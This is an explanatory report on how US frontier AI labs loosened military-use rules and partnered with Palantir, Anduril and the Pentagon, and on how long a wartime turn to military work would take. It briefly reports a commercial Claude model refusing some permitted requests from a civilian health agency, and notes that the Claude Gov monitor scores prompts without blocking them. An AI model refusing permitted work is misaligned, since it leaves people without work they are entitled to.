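# Frontier AI labs' defense partnerships since 2024 and how they would shape a wartime turn to military work

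## What would it mean to turn an AI lab to war work?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Several once had rules against military use of their models. Since 2024 they have dropped or narrowed those rules, formed partnerships with defense firms such as Palantir and Anduril, and signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025).

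The military is already a large user of commercial AI models. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers these models to its whole workforce, and more than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In a major war, especially one with China, the government might want far more from the labs than subscriptions to their models, and want it soon. How long the labs would need to provide it depends on what the government asks for.

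Wartime conversion means redirecting a lab's models, computing power or staff from commercial and research work to military work because of a war. A lab can begin this without stopping its other work, because the same model can draft a staff officer's briefing and an accountant's letter at the same time. Conversion can therefore start without any visible change at the company, unlike in 1942, when American car plants stopped making cars to make tanks and aircraft parts.

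An AI lab's turn to war work can have four levels. In the mildest, plain use, the military buys a finished model and applies it to its own tasks. Under priority, the military's requests go ahead of other customers' whenever there is not enough capacity for everyone. Under reallocation, the lab takes capacity away from other customers, or from the training of its next model, and gives it to the military. Under direction, the most extreme level, the government decides what the lab's researchers work on. Plain use draws mainly on the model, priority and reallocation on computing power, and direction on people. A lab could stay at plain use for years, even with a million soldiers asking its model questions. Lawyers dispute whether the government could force a lab to go further, for instance under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

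### What a lab consists of

The model is a file of numbers called weights. It is easy to copy, and the lab has little further role once a copy is on a military server. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in the company's favor, describes this arrangement for Anthropic's model, Claude. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model also does not change on its own, and to improve it Anthropic has to train and deliver a new one. The military can therefore keep using a model with very little of the lab's computing power or staff, at least until competing models surpass it.

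AI labs use compute, meaning AI chips and the data centers that house them, for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights against huge amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, such as a soldier's question to a chatbot. Labs may spend much more on training than on inference. Using the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026. Spending is only a rough guide to chip use, but since Anthropic spent about four times as much on research and future models, a government looking for spare capacity there would probably find more of it by postponing research than by turning customers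 away.

Cloud companies own the data centers and chips that Anthropic's models run on, and according to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing. Google and Meta, by contrast, have large data centers of their own. To take over Anthropic's compute, the government would have to deal with Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as Anthropic. All three cloud companies signed their own agreements in May 2026 to work on the Pentagon's classified networks.

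A large lab also has a few thousand specialists, and their knowledge of how to build the next model is not in the weights of the last one. Using an existing model takes only a handful of them, to adapt it and fix faults, while directed research would need a great many.

### Six requirements

Before a model can do any military work, it needs permission under the lab's own rules, a contract, security approval, compute in an approved location, people with clearances, and integration into the software the military uses.

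Permission depends on the usage policy, the contractual rules on what a lab's models may not be used for. Anthropic's policy for defense work was "a purely contractual limit", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it. By January 2026 that policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A willing company can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, but if the company refuses, this step takes as long as the refusal lasts. Changing the policy also does not retrain the model, which may still refuse requests that the new policy allows. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until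 Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Anthropic has a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers.

The Pentagon office making the purchase handles the contract. For the labs' 2025 agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Ordinary procurement follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which many commercial firms would rather avoid. A prototype agreement is faster. It is a type of "other transaction", a contract form that falls outside that regulation. The form dates from 1989, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA first received the power to use it, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, counts pilots and new defense uses of commercial technology as prototypes, which would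 cover a chatbot trial. If the Pentagon chose the supplier by competition and the prototype succeeded, it may award a production contract without competing the work again.

That last rule is the most useful one for moving quickly in wartime, since a small peacetime pilot could grow into a large order without a new competition. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in 2025 that the department does not know how many of them led to production.

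Security approval has two parts, one for the service that handles the data and one for the company that provides the service. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approves cloud services and sorts them by Impact Level, a scale of data sensitivity. The table follows DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025).

| Impact Level | Data | Staff with access to the systems |
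|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified data | No citizenship limit |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified data, including some used in military operations | US citizens, nationals and "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified data that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | US citizens only |

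The guide only goes up to Secret. Press reports and Pentagon announcements also mention an IL7, which DefenseScoop describes as covering top secret and other highly sensitive work.

DISA approves individual services rather than whole companies. A lab that runs its model inside another firm's approved cloud inherits that cloud's compliance, which saves a lot of work, but DISA still has to assess the lab's own service. Claude received approval for IL4 and IL5 in June 2025. The cloud companies and the Pentagon also evaluate each version of Claude before it goes into operational use. A signed contract does not by itself authorize a company to start work. When the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026 for work at IL6 and IL7, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had the authorization to begin.

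To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, which is separate from its employees' personal clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets the company. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for itself and must be sponsored by a government customer or a contractor that already has a clearance, so a lab with a defense partner has a possible sponsor. The senior manager and the officers in charge of security and insider threats need personal clearances, and too much foreign ownership or control disqualifies the company. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. The regulation allows interim clearances at the agency's discretion, and a government in a hurry could presumably grant more of them.

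The fourth requirement is compute in an approved place. For unclassified work, this can be an approved commercial cloud. For Secret data (IL6), DISA requires the entire infrastructure to be dedicated to government use and separate from the cloud company's other systems, even if it closely copies the commercial version. Someone would have to build that separate system or convert existing machines, which an order alone can't accomplish. This restricts inference more than training, because a lab could train a military model on its usual clusters, using unclassified data, and then move the finished weights to the secure system. Training would have to move too only if the military wanted to train a model on classified data.

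People with clearances are slow to come by. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for this workforce, reported the averages for industry in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026: 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret one. In both cases the longest phase was adjudication, the decision that follows the investigation. (Older official figures often counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so they look better than these.)

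The quickest way to staff a secret project is to borrow people who already hold clearances. Somebody who has already been vetted can transfer within the department in about two days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. Across the government, roughly four in five new workers start on a preliminary decision while their vetting continues, though the data is patchy and starting work does not by itself give them access to classified information. Newcomers from a lab would also join a backlog of investigations, which rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, even without a great-power war.

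The last of the six is integration. A model on a secure server is of limited use until someone connects it to the military's data and tools. Defense firms that do this, such as Palantir, are called integrators. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir provided the software platform and Amazon Web Services the cloud (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation. An analyst types a question, and the system searches the documents she has permission to read and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Such systems often erase the exchange when the session ends, and nobody trains the model on the documents, so it cannot later repeat them to the wrong person. When German wrote in April 2026, GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work and could not search secret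 databases in this way, so its million users did not indicate how much the models were used in intelligence or operations.

### The slowest step sets the date

Much of this can happen in parallel. Lawyers can negotiate while investigators vet the company and engineers build the integration on unclassified data. Employees can be vetted at the same time as their employer, but none of them may see classified material until both they and the company are cleared. Other steps have prerequisites. A facility clearance requires a sponsor and a genuine need for access, and a cloud company can offer an IL6 service only under a government contract.

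Suppose a hypothetical lab with no defense business agrees on the first day of a war to supply a model for a Secret network. Changing its usage policy takes a week, the contract two months, integration four months, and the secure servers six. Staff clearances take eight months, and security approval, including the facility clearance, takes twelve. Even if all six steps start on the first day, the model enters use only after a year. Signing the contract in two weeks would not change that date. If the lab had obtained its security approval before the war, the wait would fall to eight months, because of the staff clearances. If it could also borrow cleared staff from an integrator, the wait would fall to six months, and only faster work on the servers would shorten it further.

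How far labs' peacetime ties complete these steps in advance may well differ between models, compute and people. Once a usage policy, a facility clearance and a software connection exist, they can serve a thousand users or a million. But secure servers and cleared specialists are limited in number, and a supply that is ample in peacetime could meet only a small part of the demand in a war with China. Completed steps can also be reversed. Claude was already in use on classified networks when the Pentagon moved to shut Anthropic out in early 2026.

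## How did the labs' rules on military use change after 2024?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had published rules against some or all military work. By February 2025 each had removed or loosened those rules, in peacetime and without any law requiring it. In January 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove the labs' remaining control over how their models are used.

### OpenAI

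Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy dropped the words "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). It still banned harming people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI says it rewrote the policy to make it clearer and provide "more service-specific guidance", and does not mention the military.

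OpenAI said it changed the rule because it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Army Technology quoted a spokesperson as saying that the word "military" in the old policy had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, saw a shift from safety to legality, since weapons work and warfare are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower word "weapons" left room for work on command systems and other infrastructure that armies use to fight. OpenAI replied at the time that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use its models to develop weapons or injure people.

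OpenAI's later policies moved in the direction the critics expected. The October 2025 version barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", which meant the company could now approve such uses. The version in force since November 20, 2026 still bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, but OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions, so ordinary users face a stricter rule than the Pentagon does.

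Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive operations or help with choosing targets, though it reviews targeting systems more closely. A person does not have to approve every action a system takes, provided that people decide beforehand what type of target it may engage, where and for how long. A drone that hunts radar sites inside a marked area for two hours could in principle meet that condition.

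OpenAI argues that democracies need powerful AI because authoritarian states will use it anyway, and that accountable governments should make the hard decisions about force. It reviews proposals case by case, with no published deadline, and treats its past decisions as precedents. Caroline Zier, who joined with Pentagon experience, now leads the work on the company's limits on military AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

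### Anthropic

Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into government contracts. In 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. According to the company's help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, even those agencies could not use Claude for designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, disinformation, censorship or malicious cyber operations. Before making an exception, Anthropic looked at the agency's legal powers, the independent oversight it was under, and its willingness to keep talking to the company.

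The Pentagon's version was already looser because it permitted offensive cyber operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop every remaining restriction, and the company agreed to drop all except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans on different grounds. He wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could resolve the first objection, but resolving the second would probably require new legislation.

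Pentagon officials replied that the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses before or after an operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Other critics doubted that the bans meant much. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI kept announcing red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". That phrase could equally describe a self-driving supply truck, though.

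### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta's Llama models are free to download, under terms that prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defense and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that the United States would benefit if American open models rather than Chinese ones became the world standard. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model, a use Meta called unauthorized. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without Meta's knowledge, so the company had no practical way to stop the researchers, and its old ban could restrain only users who cared about the license, such as the Pentagon and its contractors.

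Google set its rule in 2018, after its engineers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It gave up its work on the program and pledged not to build weapons or other technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledge and promised instead to apply human oversight and to respect international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Human Rights Watch said the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

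Unlike the other labs' rules, Google's pledge covered what the company itself would design, as well as what customers might do with its products. Removing it therefore allowed Google's researchers to work on weapons, which changing a customer policy would not have done.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no well-known military ban to drop. According to Axios, it was the only frontier lab to bid in its own right in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI took a limited part that covered voice commands and excluded drone control and target selection. Musk has mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety.

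### The order for "any lawful use"

By the end of 2025, the labs working with the Pentagon each had their own limits on military use and their own ways of granting exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to replace these with one rule in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

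Hegseth argued mainly for speed. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. New models were to reach the military within 30 days of public release. A lab that renegotiated permitted uses for each new model could easily miss that deadline.

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal purpose, even if the lab's usage policy prohibits it. This changes who decides in a doubtful case. For example, an intelligence officer might want a model to search commercially purchased location records that include Americans. Under a usage policy that bans domestic surveillance, the lab can object that its contract forbids the search even if the law allows it. With the clause, the only question is whether the search is legal, and the Pentagon's own lawyers answer it first. Jessica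 Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, stresses this point in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) and adds that a contractor who disagrees usually gets a ruling only months or years after the use.

Supporters of the clause defend it on democratic grounds, since commanders answer to elected officials and a lab's executives do not. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said a private company should not control the military's rules. However, Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) notes that procurement law has long allowed suppliers to negotiate limits on how the government uses their products. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that the clause moves responsibility for managing risk to the government, while the same strategy treats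 testing and other safeguards as obstacles.

Both sides have a point, but the argument from democracy is weaker where the law doesn't cover a use. Congress has not written detailed rules for AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, so "lawful" can include uses that no elected body considered. The "lawful use" standard has also spread beyond the military. Tech Policy Press reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar rule that would give the government an irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose".

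xAI seems to have accepted first. A source told Axios, shortly before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" at any level of classification. OpenAI's agreement followed on February 27, and Google made its own deal for classified networks later. Toh and Mullins judge that the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it.

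The clause changed little for unclassified work. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems, and one of its sources said people on those systems were mostly making slides.

### Do OpenAI's red lines bind the Pentagon?

OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War use its AI for "all lawful purposes" and announced three red lines at the same time. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes both, along with a March 2 amendment. The red lines as announced are shorter and firmer than the contract language.

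| Red line as announced | Contract language |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed laws. Since March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
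| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |

The weapons clause forbids a use only if a law or policy outside the contract requires human control in that case. The main Pentagon rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) concludes that the qualifications in the opening sentence of the published language add almost nothing to "all lawful purposes".

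OpenAI disagrees, partly because of how it delivers the model. The Pentagon reaches the model through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the filters and other controls around it, which it calls its "safety stack". Employees with clearances are also involved. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction would rule out a drone that carries the model on board, but a model in a data center could still select targets and send them to a drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that picks targets and decides when to strike should count as part of the weapon system, wherever it runs.

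A second argument is about later changes in the law. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its directive. The contract cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot tell how this freeze would work without the full agreement. The question became practical in June 2026, when President Trump, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

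The same memorandum may conflict with the safety stack. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. A filter that blocks a lawful request nearly fits that description, unless the government has approved it. Tillipman had already asked in March whether the filter or the clause would prevail. She also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

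In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published contract papers that requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the final version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if the document was only a draft, the Pentagon evidently wanted a model that refused fewer requests.

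The limits on surveillance are the firmest of the three. Tillipman worries that the word "intentionally" could excuse a search that turns up Americans' data by accident, but the amendment explicitly covers deliberate tracking and purchased data. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services. The published wording on weapons leaves most of the judgment to the Pentagon. OpenAI's filters and staff are a stronger check than that wording, but only for as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

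### What permission is still missing

xAI and Google permit essentially all ordinary military use of their models. OpenAI permits most lawful work, though intelligence agencies need a new agreement and new kinds of use may need a review. Meta permits ordinary military use of Llama. Anthropic had approved nearly everything except the two uses it bans, but the dispute over those two put the rest of its work for the Pentagon at risk.

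A war could widen these permissions without any new negotiation. Where a contract allows any lawful use, the Pentagon can permit more by changing its policies, and Congress can by changing the law. OpenAI's contract would be an exception only if its freeze holds. The clauses cover only models, and none gives the Pentagon a claim on a lab's chips or lets it assign the lab's researchers.

Judging by the dates, written policy was rarely the main source of delay. OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024, signed its first large Pentagon contract 18 months later, and agreed to classified work only in February 2026. It said the classified work was delayed because its safeguards and systems had not been ready. Anthropic reached classified networks first, despite its tighter rules, and the Pentagon's security agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while those rules were in force.

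The old bans may still have caused delays that these dates do not show. A company that rules out military customers has little reason to seek a security clearance, hire cleared staff or find a defense partner. A lab that dropped its ban in 2024 had time to start on these slower steps before a war.

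## What did the partnerships with Palantir and Anduril make possible?

A lab that wants military customers can complete the slow steps itself or work through a company that completed them years ago. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) that put Claude on a platform approved for Secret data. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and military software. Meta's work with Anduril became public in May 2025. Of these partnerships, only Anthropic's has clearly put a frontier model into regular military use.

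### How Claude reached classified networks

Palantir's AI Platform (AIP) connects language models to an organization's own records and software. Businesses were already using Claude through it. In their joint announcement, Anthropic and Palantir cited an American insurer that had built 78 AI agents this way and cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. The partnership moved this working connection into an environment that could handle classified information.

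| What military use required | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Contract with the military | Palantir |
| Software platform approved for Secret data (IL6) | Palantir |
| Cloud servers, and SageMaker, the service that runs the model | AWS |
| Classified data and users with clearances | Defense and intelligence agencies |
| The model and the rules for its use | Anthropic |

In this arrangement, Anthropic supplied Palantir, which held the contract with the Pentagon. A memo by the Pentagon's Emil Michael refers to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Deemed a ‘National Security Threat’* (2026), an article on an investor site, identifies that contractor as Palantir. Anthropic's usage policy also applied indirectly, because the companies that ran the platforms agreed to it. The Pentagon could get Claude without negotiating with Anthropic, and did so for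 months before the two signed a direct agreement in July 2025.

Each new version of Claude must pass tests before it replaces the old one. After Anthropic trains and delivers the model, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

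After that, Anthropic has no access to the model. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from that claim, and the court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate appeal, states that the company can influence how its models behave for the Pentagon only before they go into use.

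The ordinary version of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, which would make it nearly useless to an intelligence analyst, so Anthropic trained its Claude Gov models to handle such material better. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025. They can analyze documents marked Top Secret, according to an earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026).

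Claude Gov also has weaker controls on its users. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

### How much time did the partnership save?

Claude went live on Palantir's Secret-level platform in early November 2024. Anthropic's own authorization for IL4 and IL5 came about seven months later, in June 2025, and covered only unclassified work. The partnership's lead on Secret data was therefore longer than seven months.

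Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, but the court does not say when the vetting began or ended. The company's restrictions on Claude Gov were in force when the clearance came, so the decision fell between March 2025, when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and the end of February 2026, when the government broke with the company. Claude had been running on a Secret-level platform for 4 to 16 months when Anthropic received the clearance.

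These dates also imply that the vetting began by August 2024, before Anthropic announced the partnership, so Anthropic was pursuing both routes at once. Palantir's approvals let the military use Claude while the government vetted Anthropic, but they did not speed up the vetting.

The real time saved was probably greater, because Anthropic would also have needed separate government servers and DISA's approval for the service to offer Claude on a Secret network without partners. But the partnership also took time to prepare, and the companies have not said how much. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news report from the time, mentions that some Claude models had reached GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for American government work, in the summer of 2024, so Amazon and Anthropic had already done some of the work for government customers before Palantir joined.

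Axios observed in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that companies that already understood government contracting had a head start in selling AI to agencies. Partnering with such a company would most help a lab starting from nothing, like the hypothetical one that needed a year to get its model onto a Secret network. If the integrator already has the approval, servers, cleared staff and a suitable contract, the wait falls to roughly the four months of integration, plus testing. The wait could be even shorter if the integrator already sells the lab's model to businesses, as Palantir did with Claude.

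### Palantir's Maven Smart System

An integrator also gives a lab access to users. Palantir's most important military product is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, the program Google had left. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and reports, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and helps officers plan what to do about them. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A lab whose model went into Maven could reach those users without persuading each headquarters to buy a new product.

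Claude became part of Maven. A language model like Claude is better suited to reading reports, answering questions about them and drafting plans than to spotting vehicles in satellite images, which is mostly done by other kinds of AI. *Anthropic Refusal*, published in February 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. The military later used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran.

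Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Sankar's company sells the software, and his figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the targets. But if the true saving were even a tenth of that, a military that already had Maven would begin a large war with a considerable advantage in planning.

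Maven has continued to spread since the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026. But Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a ruling in the government's favor the month before.

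Palantir still works with Anthropic, according to Sankar, Palantir's CTO (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). In March, the government's lawyers told the district court that defense contractors could keep using Anthropic's products for work unrelated to the Pentagon, at least under the designation that court was reviewing. They also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system, so a lab can contribute to military software even when its model is barred from running inside it.

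### OpenAI, Meta and Anduril

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on December 4, 2024. OpenAI's models were to help defend American and allied forces against drone attacks, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that records AI companies' conduct. A Washington Post summary on the same page says Anduril would build the technology into the drone-defense systems it sells to the Pentagon.

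Drone defense was a natural place for OpenAI to begin because its usage policy still prohibited using the models to harm people, and shooting down an unmanned aircraft usually doesn't injure anyone. A language model's role in such a system is less clear. An operator may have only seconds to react, so the model would probably be more useful for sorting sensor reports and suggesting priorities than for aiming an interceptor.

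Neither company appears to have published any results. Anduril's own drone-defense work has advanced. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anduril's command software, Lattice, featured in the exercise, which the US military's Northern Command held in September 2026. It is not publicly known whether any OpenAI model took part, so the exercise is evidence of what Anduril can do but little evidence of what the partnership achieved.

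OpenAI's partnership with Anduril could still become valuable because Anduril is now an important integrator in its own right. In October 2026 the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to keep expanding Next Generation Command and Control, the service's new battlefield command system (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*). If Anduril built OpenAI's models into that system, the models could reach Army units the way Claude reached Maven's users. OpenAI no longer needs Anduril for ordinary access to classified networks, though, because it has had its own agreement with the Pentagon since February 2026.

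Meta's partnership with Anduril is mainly about equipment. The two companies planned to build mixed-reality headsets, which lay digital information over a soldier's view of the world, under a contract that Anduril had taken over from Microsoft, according to *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025). Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, had earlier founded Oculus, the headset company that Meta bought in 2014. The partnership draws more on Meta's headset business than on its AI research. Anduril wouldn't need a partnership to put Meta's Llama models in the headsets, because Meta already allowed defense contractors to use them.

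Meta and Anduril also face competition from Rivet, a startup developing smart glasses for soldiers in the same field, which the Army calls Soldier Borne Mission Command. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier giving orders to an AI agent that commands robots and drones. If a product like that succeeds, many soldiers would use AI through equipment made by a company that doesn't train frontier models.

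### What would carry over into a war?

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir shows that an integrator can quickly make a lab's model available to the military. Once the model is connected to Maven, a new headquarters can start using it without the lab being vetted again. The same connections make it easier to add other labs' models, which would be useful if one of them proved much better at a wartime task. The military would still have to test each new version, and in a war that testing might be one of the few steps left to shorten.

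The partnership gives the military very little of the lab's computing power. Claude ran on AWS servers inside Palantir's secure environment, and nothing in the published arrangement gives the Pentagon a claim on the chips that Anthropic uses for its other customers or for training. If the secure servers could handle 5,000 analysts at once and a war brought 20,000, the other 15,000 couldn't use any spare capacity in Anthropic's commercial service for Secret work, because those chips are outside the approved network. The Pentagon would have to ask Amazon for more secure servers, and Anthropic's cooperation would hardly help.

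The Pentagon would also get few of the lab's staff along with the model. Palantir's engineers connect the model to military data, and the lab needs only enough staff to deliver new versions and respond to feedback. According to Anthropic's brief, some of its employees obtained personal clearances, so the company would start a war with some people able to discuss classified work. But helping the Pentagon fix a faulty deployment is a very different job from training a new model to find submarines, which would take a team of researchers. The Pentagon could not get that team by enlarging its contract with Palantir.

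Meta's work with Anduril may involve more engineering by the lab itself, because it includes designing the headset. But those engineers know about displays and sensors, so moving more of them to military work would do little to turn Meta's AI research toward the war. Too little is public about OpenAI's work with Anduril to tell how many staff took part.

An integrator can reduce a lab's need to prepare. A lab that reaches the military through Palantir can earn defense revenue without building its own secure servers or hiring many cleared staff, both of which would be scarce in a war. Anthropic sought its own clearance anyway, but another lab might rely on its partner indefinitely.

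### Does an integrator add a point of failure?

Critics can object that this route makes the military depend on several companies at once. The lab, the integrator and the cloud provider all have to keep working together, and some systems involve more firms. German describes Unstructured, which converts files into a form AI systems can search, and Arize AI, which tests the systems for errors. A failure at any of these companies, or a dispute between them, could interrupt the service.

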